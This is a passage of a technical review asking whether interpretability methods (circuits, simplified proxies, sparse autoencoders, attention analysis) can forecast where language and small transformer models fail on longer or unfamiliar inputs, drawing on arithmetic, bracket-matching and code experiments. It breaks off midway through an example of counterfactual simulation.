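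*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split. Across models trained with different seeds, accuracy on longer sums formed two clusters, one high and one low, so few models scored near the average. Chance mattered less on a counting task, where every model of one depth was nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60.

Even the typical length of sum a model can handle is hard to extrapolate. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 10, 20 and 30 digits, and the models managed 10, 25 and 45 digits respectively. Those are 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the training length, so continuing the pattern gives 70 digits for a model trained on up to 40. That model managed 100, the longest length they tested. Model size is no better a guide. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on 15-digit sums couldn't add 20-digit numbers at any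 size from 50 million to 3 billion parameters.

Researchers could in principle use circuits to tell the ten models apart, because their weights differ. To test this, they would examine each model using only sums of up to 40 digits, record the length at which they expect it to fail, and then run the longer sums. The error analysis suggests that this would work better for some failures than for others. In models trained on 10-digit sums without labels, errors at 11 digits often came from adding digits next to the correct ones. An attention head that attends one column off would explain this, and researchers could predict the exact wrong answer if they knew the size and direction of the offset.

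The best type of model in the study, by contrast, showed no systematic errors. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Errors were spread fairly evenly across digit positions and were about as common with carries as without. If each digit has a small, independent chance of being wrong, accuracy declines smoothly with length. With a 1% chance per digit, for example, a model would get 67% of 40-digit answers right and 37% of 100-digit answers. A circuit might help researchers estimate the error rate per digit, but it would not identify which sums the model would get wrong.

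### Comparing circuits across lengths

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed that a model generalises when it uses the same circuit across different versions of a task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives each connection a score:

c(e) = average loss with connection e ablated − average loss of the intact model

Each kind of input gives a ranking of the connections by score. The correlation between two such rankings shows how similar the circuits are, and a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

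Sun applied this to Gemma-2 2B, a language model with more than 79,000 connections, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Grouping combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. Sums of a 2-digit and a 6-digit number fell into different families depending on which number came first, and accuracy was 47% in one order and 70% in the other. A model that treated a + b as equal to b + a should handle both orders the same way.

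However, the link between family and accuracy is weak. Sums of a 3-digit and an 8-digit number also fell into different families depending on the order, yet accuracy was 33% in one order and 34% in the other. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length either, so a single breaking length would describe this model badly. The model got 22% of sums right when both numbers had eight digits, but only 3% when the first had eight and the second had six.

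Sun says that circuit stability can predict length generalisation, but the evidence is a correlation between measurements at the same lengths. Sun extracted a circuit for each of the 64 combinations and compared these circuits with the model's accuracy on the same combinations, so the study did not forecast accuracy at an unseen length. Sun also argues that a model with a different algorithm for every length must eventually fail because its capacity is finite. This is the weakest kind of prediction, because it does not give the length at which the model will fail.

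The method could also miss the cause of a length failure. When Sun patched activations, both sums in each pair had the same numbers of digits, so a connection that carried only length or position would have received a low score.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) offers another internal measure, the similarity between the attention circuits a model uses for a main task and a related one. It studied cases in which training on longer examples of the related task helps the model with longer inputs on the main task. Across stages of training, this benefit was usually greater when the two circuits were more similar. Here too, the researchers compared the circuits with generalisation they had already measured, and they did not predict the length at which a model would break.

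### A three-digit circuit on six-digit sums

The study that comes closest to connecting a detailed circuit with length is Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*. Kruthoff trained two-layer models on three-digit sums with answers below 1,000. The models produce all the answer digits at once, so they don't face the difficulty of writing the first digit before working out the carries. Six models with different initial weights all reached perfect accuracy, and Kruthoff describes their method in four steps:

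1. Attention in the first layer brings together the two digits in each column.
2. The first layer works out whether they sum to ten or more.
3. A head in the second layer helps decide which columns receive a carry.
4. The final MLP adds the carry.

Ablations support the last step well. On sums with a carry into the first digit only, removing the final MLP cut accuracy on that digit to 14%. In the other 86% of cases, adding one to the model's answer for that digit by hand made it correct.

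Kruthoff trained new models on three-digit sums, padded with leading zeros to leave room for six digits, and they got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Someone who took the four steps literally would have predicted success, because none of the steps depends on the number of columns. Kruthoff writes that the failure was "expected", but didn't base that expectation on the circuit.

One model that Kruthoff examined more closely got about 20% of six-digit sums right halfway through training and 2% at the end. At the halfway point, its attention linked the digits correctly in all six columns, and one head passed on information about carries. But the first layer separated column totals of ten or more from smaller totals less cleanly in the three unfamiliar columns than in the familiar ones. With more training, the model kept improving on three-digit sums but lost some of the correct attention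 patterns in the unfamiliar columns.

Kruthoff isn't sure why this happened. One possible reason is that the extra columns always contained zeros during training. The right answer there was always zero, so the model didn't need to keep the machinery for adding in those columns. The comparison does show that a model's internals can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in its performance on short sums. But Kruthoff got the attention patterns by running the model on six-digit sums, and knew its accuracy on them, so this is an after-the-fact explanation.

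The partly built circuit also helps explain why training on a few longer sums can repair the model. Adding 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 three-digit ones raised six-digit accuracy to 93%. Briefly training the halfway model on 500 six-digit sums gave 94% and barely changed its weights. Earlier work had already shown that a few long examples can help, so the repair's success wasn't a new prediction from the circuit. The repair also worked much less well in models that write one digit at a time, where 500 added examples brought six-digit accuracy to only 59% and harmed three-digit performance.

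### Failures hidden behind other failures

In Kruthoff's experiment, longer sums had both unfamiliar positions and larger numbers. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separated the two ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums cover all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry that can occur in a column, so a model that had learned to add column by column would have all it needed for three-digit sums.

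The models failed on a longer layout even when the numbers were no larger. In the training format, where 49 + 7 appears as 49+07=056, accuracy was 92%. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, it fell to 0.08%. Four of five other ways of handling position or layout didn't solve this. The fifth, which included the longer layout in training, raised accuracy on the rewritten sums to 44%, but accuracy in the original format dropped to 59%.

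Repairing the layout exposed another problem, and each further repair exposed the next:

| Problem | What the new training examples taught | Measure | Before or control | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | Small sums in the longer layout | Small sums right in that layout | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Hundreds digit only signals a carry | The value of the upper digits | Top two answer digits right, no carry into the hundreds | 0.02% | 68.9% |
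| Upper and lower digits don't fit together | Lower digits alongside the correct upper digits | Whole answer right, no carry into the hundreds | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Tens digit too low or too high | The direction of the tens error | Whole answer right, carry into the thousands | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The rows come from separate experiments, and the last is from a larger model, so the figures don't show one continuous improvement. In the experiments on the second and third problems, controls trained on the same amount of extra data without the relevant content improved much less or not at all.

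The second problem could have led to an exact forecast. When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry from the tens and 0 otherwise. A model that learned only this rule would write 1 as the hundreds digit of 289 + 173, where the correct digit is 4. Shintani found that the models, when given the correct earlier part of the answer, strongly favoured the carry digit over the true one, and that the targeted examples reversed this preference. Anyone could have made this forecast from the training data without a circuit, but Shintani presents the preference as a finding and reports no earlier prediction.

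Shintani inferred the stages from outputs, scores for possible next digits, attention and the effects of repairs, but did not reconstruct a full circuit or predict a breaking length. Shintani tested only the step from two digits to three, and the original model already failed at three. Before the layout repair, a correct forecast about the hundreds digit might have looked wrong because the layout problem also spoiled the rest of the answer.

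## Why do explanations that fit familiar inputs mispredict new ones?

Kruthoff's four steps for three-digit addition wrongly implied that the model would also succeed on six-digit sums. When an explanation exists only in words, it is hard to work out why such a forecast fails, because people can disagree about what the explanation implies for a new input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing explanations that can be run.

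Researchers who interpret a model often start by simplifying its activations, for example by plotting them in two or three dimensions. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified activations back into the model to create a simplified proxy, a copy of the model with only the information a researcher would have seen in the plot. They then compared the proxy with the original model on new inputs. Where the two disagree, a forecast based on the simplified activations would probably be wrong.

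### A bracket model and its simplified copies

The model is a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer, and vectors of 32 numbers. It learned to predict the next symbol in properly nested strings with 20 types of bracket. After `([]`, for instance, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`, because the round bracket is the only one still open. The training strings were at most ten levels deep. The researchers scored the model on closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets.

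The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. From plots of the activations, Friedman and colleagues concluded that the model works roughly like an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand:

1. In the first layer, work out the depth at every position.
2. In the second layer, find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.
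3. Write the closing bracket of the same type.

For the second step, the attention head turns the current position into a vector called a query and every position it can attend to into a vector called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. All three simplifications change only this step. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and the proxy keeps only the first few. Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group. The researchers fitted both to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention, which needs no data, gives all the attention to the best-matching position, whereas the original head spreads some of it over other positions.

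A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. One test set used structures from the training data but changed the bracket types. Two others had new structures, one with strings of up to 32 symbols and one with longer strings. The last had strings nested up to 20 levels deep, which is deeper than in training.

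| Test strings | Full model | Proxy with four SVD dimensions | Proxy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | Perfect | Same prediction nearly 100% of the time | Close match |
| New structure, short or long | Nearly perfect | Departs considerably from the model | Close match |
| Deeper than in training | About 75% correct | Departs from the model | Slightly more accurate than the model |

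Clustering produced the same kind of gap as SVD.

### Forecasting failures that never happen

Based on the four-dimensional proxy, we would expect the model to make errors on new structures, but it makes almost none. The plots suggest that the proxy lost information needed to tell some depths apart. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This helps the model because the bracket it needs is always at a depth of the same parity, but that direction can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 3.

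A hypothetical, even cruder proxy shows how this could mislead. It uses only whether a depth is odd or even, and picks the most recent opening bracket that fits. After `([]`, the depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at an odd depth is `(`, so the proxy is right. After `([{}]`, the depth is also 1, but `{` is at depth 3 and is more recent, so the proxy writes `}` instead of `)`. It fails whenever the string has gone at least two levels deeper since the bracket it needs. The real proxies also tended to miss by an even number of places on new structures, although they usually chose a bracket that was too early rather than too late.

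An eight-dimensional proxy explained some of the model's mistakes. At depths of ten or less, when either the proxy or the model made a mistake, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. But beyond depth ten the two made different kinds of mistakes, and at depths 11 and 12 the proxy did poorly in cases where the model succeeded.

Long structures almost never repeat, so the strings with familiar structures had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than typical training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. These strings are in-distribution in the usual sense, and only the deeper strings are out-of-distribution. The four-dimensional proxy therefore failed on ordinary inputs, and testing it on a fair sample of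 them would have exposed the failure.

### Missing failures that do happen

One-hot attention passed every test except the one on deeper strings, where it made the opposite mistake and overestimated the model's accuracy. On those strings, the model often attends most to the correct bracket but also attends too much to the wrong ones. The later parts of the model then receive a mixture of signals and may choose the wrong bracket type. The proxy passes on only the strongest signal, so it gets some of these cases right. Summarising the head as "attends to the matching bracket" would lead to the same overestimate, because the summary leaves out the stray attention that causes the errors.

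Whether a simplified model does better or worse than the original on new inputs thus depends on what the simplification removes. SVD removed information the original needs to succeed, while one-hot attention removed interference that makes it fail.

### Directions that vary little can decide the answer

SVD keeps the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers who use it assume that these directions matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption with small networks trained to report two facts about a row of bits. The easy fact was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. In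 an example from *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an easy fact explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and a hard one only about 5%.

When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions, a network still output the easy fact perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard fact improved only when they kept at least four directions. Removing the strongest directions instead reduced accuracy more on the easy fact. This imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy facts first. There are also more ways to compute a hard fact, which spreads its signal over more directions.

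Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results for simplified proxies. If familiar inputs need only the strong features, discarding the weak ones does no visible harm until the model meets an input that needs them. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the underlying point as a formula:

importance of a direction = variance × sensitivity

SVD measures how much activations vary along a direction, but not sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the activation moves in that direction. In GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers, yet keeping only those two ruins the model's predictions. That damage shows on ordinary text, but damage is harder to notice when sensitivity depends on the input. In a short, shallow string, whether the bracket depth is odd or even may be enough to determine the answer, so finer differences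 in depth have almost no effect. In a longer string, those differences can determine which bracket the model writes.

Friedman and colleagues also consider the simpler explanation that the data used to fit the proxies lacked the relevant cases. This can't account for the failures on new strings from the training distribution, since the researchers fitted the proxies to strings of the same kind, but it may well contribute to the failures on more deeply nested strings. The activations for brackets beyond depth ten lie roughly where the pattern at shallower depths would place them, but closer together. The model may separate them along directions that hardly vary in shallower strings and that the fit therefore discarded. The researchers did not predict precisely where these activations would lie, and say they would have had to reverse-engineer the lower layers to do so.

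A theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes the danger more general. Suppose an explanation's loss is within ε₀ of the model's on the training distribution, but exceeds it by δ in some rare region. For the explanation to do worse than the model by at least Δ overall, it is enough that this share of the inputs comes from that region:

λ = (Δ + ε₀) / δ

If ε₀ is 0.01 and δ is 0.5, moving a fifth of the inputs into the region produces an excess loss of at least 0.09. This bound is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't show where the region is, which anyone forecasting errors needs to know.

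### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. Each had four layers of four heads and was trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers tested the models on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, mainly in cases where the original model was right.

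Agreement was consistently lower for the unfamiliar languages than for familiar Java, but more deeply nested Java showed no discernible gap when averaged over all characters. The researchers suggest that other clues in human-written code help indicate which bracket comes next, so a proxy that handles depth badly can still be right. Two results support this. A gap did appear for more deeply nested Java when they looked only at closing brackets, and it grew somewhat when they reassigned the bracket types at random and added more types, which would weaken those clues.

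The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the nearby text, larger for closing brackets, and largest for repeated words, such as a variable name that had appeared earlier in the function. Much of the gap for repeated words came from a single head. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the model's prediction stayed the same for 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in another language. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. The head must find the exact place to copy from, so a small loss of detail can send it to the wrong one.

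Gaps are therefore most likely on the algorithmic parts of a task, but they don't appear on every new input. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues report a test on SCAN, a set of simple instructions that a model must translate into actions. They found no discernible gap when the instructions used the verb "jump" in new combinations, and a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training. Earlier work had found that models that generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to the other verbs would probably work for "jump" too.

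In the code experiment, the proxies matched the original model's predictions less often when the model was wrong than when it was right, on both familiar and unfamiliar code. Circuits for the name task had the same weakness, although they simplify the model in a different way.

### Many attention patterns solve the same task

The proxies were based on a reasonable interpretation of the bracket model, that the second head looks for the matching bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can do the task without any such head. They studied two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. One of their constructions spreads the second layer's attention evenly over the whole string and still handles strings of any length.

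The model matches brackets by adding a vector to a running total for each opening bracket and the opposite vector for its partner, so the two cancel. Only the brackets that are still open remain in the total, each marked with its depth, and the MLP can identify the deepest one. An attention plot of this model would be completely uniform, so it would show nothing about how the model matches brackets.

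What all perfect models of this type share is a balance condition. In plain words, a bracket pair that has already closed must have no effect on later predictions:

weight(opening) × value(opening) + weight(closing) × value(closing) = 0

The value is the vector that a position contributes, and the weight is how strongly the head attends to it before the model rescales the total. For the two terms to cancel every time, the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner has to be the same whichever bracket the model is processing. Many attention patterns satisfy this. Wen and colleagues prove that, under minor technical assumptions, a model must meet the condition to predict optimally at every length:

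1. Take a string with an open bracket and insert the same matched pair into it again and again.
2. If the pair doesn't cancel exactly, each copy leaves a small remainder, and the remainders add up.
3. After enough copies, they swamp the signal from the open bracket, and the output no longer depends on its type.
4. The correct answer does depend on its type, so the model must eventually fail.

This gives a reason to expect failure on long strings even in a model that is excellent on short ones. Suppose each pair leaves a remainder 1% as large as the signal from the open bracket, and all the remainders point the same way. In a string of 27 symbols, there are at most 13 pairs, and the remainders come to 13% of the signal. In a string of 450 symbols, there can be more than 220 pairs, and the remainders come to more than twice the signal. (The 1% is made up, but a second theorem confirms the general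 relationship: the remainder that a nearly optimal model can afford shrinks in proportion to the length of the string.)

Wen and colleagues trained models on strings of fewer than 28 symbols and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Models that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate on the long strings. The researchers then penalized models during training when adding matched brackets to the front of a string changed the output. The penalty reduced violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The brackets made the training strings only slightly longer, so the added length probably doesn't explain the improvement.

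The violation is useful for forecasting because researchers can calculate it from the model's weights and first-layer outputs without running a long string. They could use it to rank models before testing them. It doesn't predict the length at which a model will fail or which strings it will get wrong. Wen and colleagues compared it with accuracies they had measured, not with forecasts.

Trained models differ in their attention patterns. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on familiar strings. The difference fell to 0.24 when the first layer could pass on only type and depth, so the variation depends partly on the models' design.

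Another theorem shows that one can approximate any given smaller transformer by deleting weights from a large enough random one. In the same way, one can build two models that do different things but are identical in any one chosen weight matrix, so no one could tell from that matrix alone which model they had. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such pairs.

These results rule out identifying an algorithm from one part at a time, though, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, it may still be possible to do so by studying how the parts work together. Confusing two algorithms that are both correct on all strings doesn't lead to wrong predictions about errors. Predictions can go wrong when two models behave alike on short strings but differently on long ones, because the small remainders that separate them may not be visible in an attention plot.

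### Learned dictionaries on unfamiliar text

Researchers often simplify a large language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Like SVD, these methods can favour directions with high variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the variance in a model's activations while missing 33% of the variance outside the strongest direction.

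A transcoder can also fit familiar data by a different method from the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah describes as very preliminary, demonstrates this with a model that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised that input and output the memorised answer, although the model treats it like any other. Olah warns that such substitutes may behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs. Penalising the transcoder for responding differently from the model to small changes in the input largely removed the memorised feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related problem in transcoders that write to several layers at once. These transcoders can replace a multi-step calculation with one-step shortcuts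 that give the same results.

The dictionary of learned directions may be wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They left certain combinations of concepts out of training. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. Replacing the part that chooses the directions with a careful search for each input didn't fix this, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. The same search with the true dictionary was almost perfect.

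Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied what happens when a language model moves to a new kind of text, such as financial filings. The directions in which its activations are largest change, and a dictionary learned from the old text no longer covers them well. If Δ is the distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those the model now uses most, the avoidable part of the error in representing the activations has these limits:

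(γ/2) × Δ² ≤ avoidable error ≤ (β/2) × Δ²

Here γ and β depend on how unevenly the new activations spread across directions. If γ is above zero, any mismatch causes some prediction error.

Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 activations from the new text and no correct answers. To test it, they removed the 32 most important features and measured how far the model's score for its output fell. A larger fall means the output depends more on those features. For a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the repair increased the fall from 0.737 to 0.963. For a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1 8B, the fall increased only from 0.789 to 0.794.

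Rotating the GPT-2 dictionary without refitting it removed the mismatch entirely, but the figure fell to 0.44, so covering the right directions is not enough. The method also chooses directions by the size of the activations along them, and could miss a weak direction that determines the answer. Because it needs activations from the new text, researchers can apply it only after running the model on text of that kind. Lim and colleagues used it to improve explanations of what the model was doing on such text, and did not try to forecast its errors.

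## Must an explanation be causally correct to predict behaviour?

The simplified proxies mispredicted the bracket model because they left out information it needs or interference that causes it to fail. Even so, a forecast may not require a correct causal account. A pattern inside a model could indicate what the model will do without helping to cause it, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Li and colleagues found such patterns in small bracket classifiers. However, in a 2025 study of language models, presented at ICML, Huang and colleagues found that the most reliable signals on unfamiliar inputs were those with a causal role in the answer.

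### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 of these classifiers on strings of round brackets whose true/false labels fit two rules:

- Equal count: a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting: a string is true if it has equal numbers and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

The rules give different results for `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so it is true under the equal-count rule. But its depth (opening minus closing brackets so far) goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The −1 marks a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it, so the string is false under the nesting rule.

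Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()`. The test set contained 1,000 strings like `())(`. A model that labels them all true is counting, and one that labels them all false is checking the nesting.

The models had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For each of the 18 settings, the researchers trained 15 models with different initial weights or data orders. All 270 labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for the new strings differed widely. Sixty-six models labelled every new string true, and 61 of those had a single layer. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90% of the new strings false, but only three of these labelled all of them false, so "follows the nesting rule" describes the other 25 only approximately.

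### Forecasting the rule from attention

The models give their label at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends from that marker. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every position below zero more attention than every other position, or the reverse. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that had both kinds of position. Most such heads were of two types:

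- A violation-detecting head attends to positions below zero, where the string breaks the nesting rule.
- A sign-matching head attends to positions below zero if the string ends below zero, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

Models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. The researchers repeatedly split the models at random into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing, and forecasts based on these heads had an AUC-ROC of 0.85. But forecasts based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay did better, at 0.95. For example, one-layer models never learn the nesting rule, so the number of layers alone is enough to predict the outcome for a third of the models.

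The attention patterns were more useful for comparing models with the same settings. When the researchers held out all 30 models with a given number of layers and weight decay, the forecast from attention reached 0.73, while the forecast from settings fell to 0.54, close to chance. The forecast from settings was almost certain to fall, because the 30 models differed only in their random seeds and in the number of heads, which has little effect here. The 0.73 is therefore the better measure of what looking inside the models adds. An earlier version of the paper had already reported how all 270 models behaved, so the forecast was not strictly made in advance.

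### Ablating the patterns

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use these patterns by replacing every head's attention with an even spread over all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then applied the nesting rule less well to new strings, as expected if those heads help, but models with sign-matching heads applied it better. The original attention in the sign-matching models had therefore made them apply the rule less well, even though sign-matching heads were about as strongly associated with nesting as violation-detecting heads. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

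This may be because of where the sign-matching heads attend. All the new strings end at depth zero, so these heads attend to positions at depth zero or above and away from the positions below zero that break the rule. The researchers suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

However, this reversal appears only when the researchers sort heads by what they do on the new strings. To make a forecast, they have to sort heads by what they do on familiar strings, and ablation then tended to make models worse at nesting, whichever type of head they had. About 25% of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on new ones, which probably explains part of the difference. The heads used for the forecast may help the models more than the reversal suggests.

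The results also show that testing causes only on familiar data can mislead. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by about half a percentage point on average, but it had large effects on new strings. Tests on familiar strings alone would therefore have suggested that the models barely need their attention patterns. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so the damage on familiar strings was a poor guide to the damage on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. They conclude that finding no effect on familiar data is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

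A quarter of the sign-matching heads change role, which causes a similar difficulty. A description of such a head could be correct for every familiar string and still be wrong for a new kind of string. An algorithm that includes the step "attend to positions whose depth has the same sign as the final depth" would then mispredict the model's behaviour, even if every causal test on familiar data had supported it.

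### A shortcut that appears only on new inputs

Some one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither rule on the new strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it didn't, so `())(` was true and `)(()` was false. On familiar strings, this shortcut would be only about 75% accurate, because half of the false strings also begin with an opening bracket. Yet these models scored above 99% on familiar strings, so they must have been doing something other than just checking the first bracket.

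Li and colleagues think the models learn the shortcut early in training and later learn to suppress it, but only on strings like those in the training data. Supporting this, many one-layer models seem to pass through a stage in which they use the shortcut on new strings. With weight decay, none still use it at the end of training, perhaps because weight decay removes circuits the model no longer needs.

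The leftover circuit is a problem for both answers to the question. It has no detectable effect on familiar strings, so a causally correct account of how the model labels them could omit it and then predict the wrong behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The forecast from attention doesn't identify the circuit either. One-layer models have no hierarchical heads, so the forecast is correct that they won't follow the nesting rule, but it doesn't show whether they will count brackets or look at the first symbol.

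### The same test with English questions

The latest version of the paper adds a second task, in which language models turn a statement into a yes/no question. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would write "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so moving the first auxiliary gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary.

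Li and colleagues studied 79 models of about 19 million parameters each that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59, at least one head in the first three layers attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model began the question. Whether a model had such a head predicted which rule it would favour on new sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. This is stronger evidence for examining a model's internals to predict its behaviour than the 0.85 for the bracket models, because a forecast based on design and training settings would have been the same for all 79.

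Ablating these heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point and had no effect on familiar ones. So the heads predict the rule but don't seem to implement it or interfere with it, unless other parts of the model compensate for their loss. The researchers therefore treat the reversal in the bracket models as proof that a reversal is possible, not as a general result.

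### The instrumentalist view

Li and colleagues defend their approach with a distinction from the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory refer to real things. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we observe, and that a quark may be just a convenient variable. On the instrumentalist view, a depth-tracking head belongs in an account of a model if it helps predict the model's behaviour, whether or not the model relies on it. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which use correlations across many people. They argue that editing a single gene can be less informative because it may disrupt unrelated processes.

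They also distinguish a model's algorithm ("this model checks nesting") from its implementation ("it checks nesting with this head"). In the bracket models with sign-matching heads, the claim about the algorithm can be roughly true while the claim about the implementation is false. Forecasting the model's labels requires only the first claim. This is perhaps the best argument for the instrumentalist answer, but it also partly supports the other side, because the forecast relies on a correct account of the model's rule. It would be a problem if the researchers had the wrong rule and still predicted the right labels.

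Medicine has a precedent for predicting an outcome without knowing the mechanism. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had worked out the biology. The researchers looked for similar markers in image classifiers by measuring how the images of each class spread out in a network's activations. They then trained a simple classifier for new types of image on top of each network. Networks that had compressed each original class too tightly tended to do worse on the new types. When the researchers compared two published versions of the same network, using the markers to choose the better version worked in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version that was more accurate on familiar images worked in only 37%.

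The markers stopped working when the new images were noisy or otherwise corrupted copies of familiar types, where accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor. Chou and colleagues found this limit by testing. Without an explanation of why compression goes with poor transfer, it is hard to know in advance which other changes will make the markers fail.

### Why a correlation may not carry over

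Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general case for causal explanations. They use a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Rung | Question | Example for a depth-tracking head |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | Do models with this head tend to follow the nesting rule? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does ablating the head change how often the model follows the rule? |
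| Counterfactual | For this particular input, would changing A have changed B? | Would the model have labelled `())(` differently without the head? |

Evidence on one rung isn't enough to answer questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, two bracket models can agree on almost every familiar string but follow different rules.

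Against a purely practical view of interpretability, they argue that success on a test carries over to other cases only if the test rules out alternative internal explanations that would also pass it but fail in those cases. A correlation that works today may depend on a condition that nobody has identified. With a well-specified causal account, researchers would know which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it doesn't hold. For a safety-critical system, they would need to know this before deployment.

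This is a good argument against trusting correlations blindly, but Joshi and colleagues accept that an intervention also supports claims only about the conditions in which it was tested. In the bracket models, the effects of ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effects on new ones.

### Checking the causes on each input

Huang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by examining the model's activations on each input they want to judge. They start with an algorithm that earlier researchers proposed for a task and search for where the model stores each intermediate variable. To find each one, they take pairs of inputs that the model answers correctly and look for a small set of directions in the activations. Copying the activation along only those directions from one input to the other should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

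Suppose the model has to say whether an item priced at $8 costs between $5 and $12. The algorithm has two variables: whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. Counterfactual simulation checks the first variable as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and save the part of the activation that should hold the variable, whose value here is "yes".
2. Choose another question that the model has already answered correctly, such as whether $7 lies between $10 and $15. The price is below the upper bound but not above the lower one, so the answer is no.
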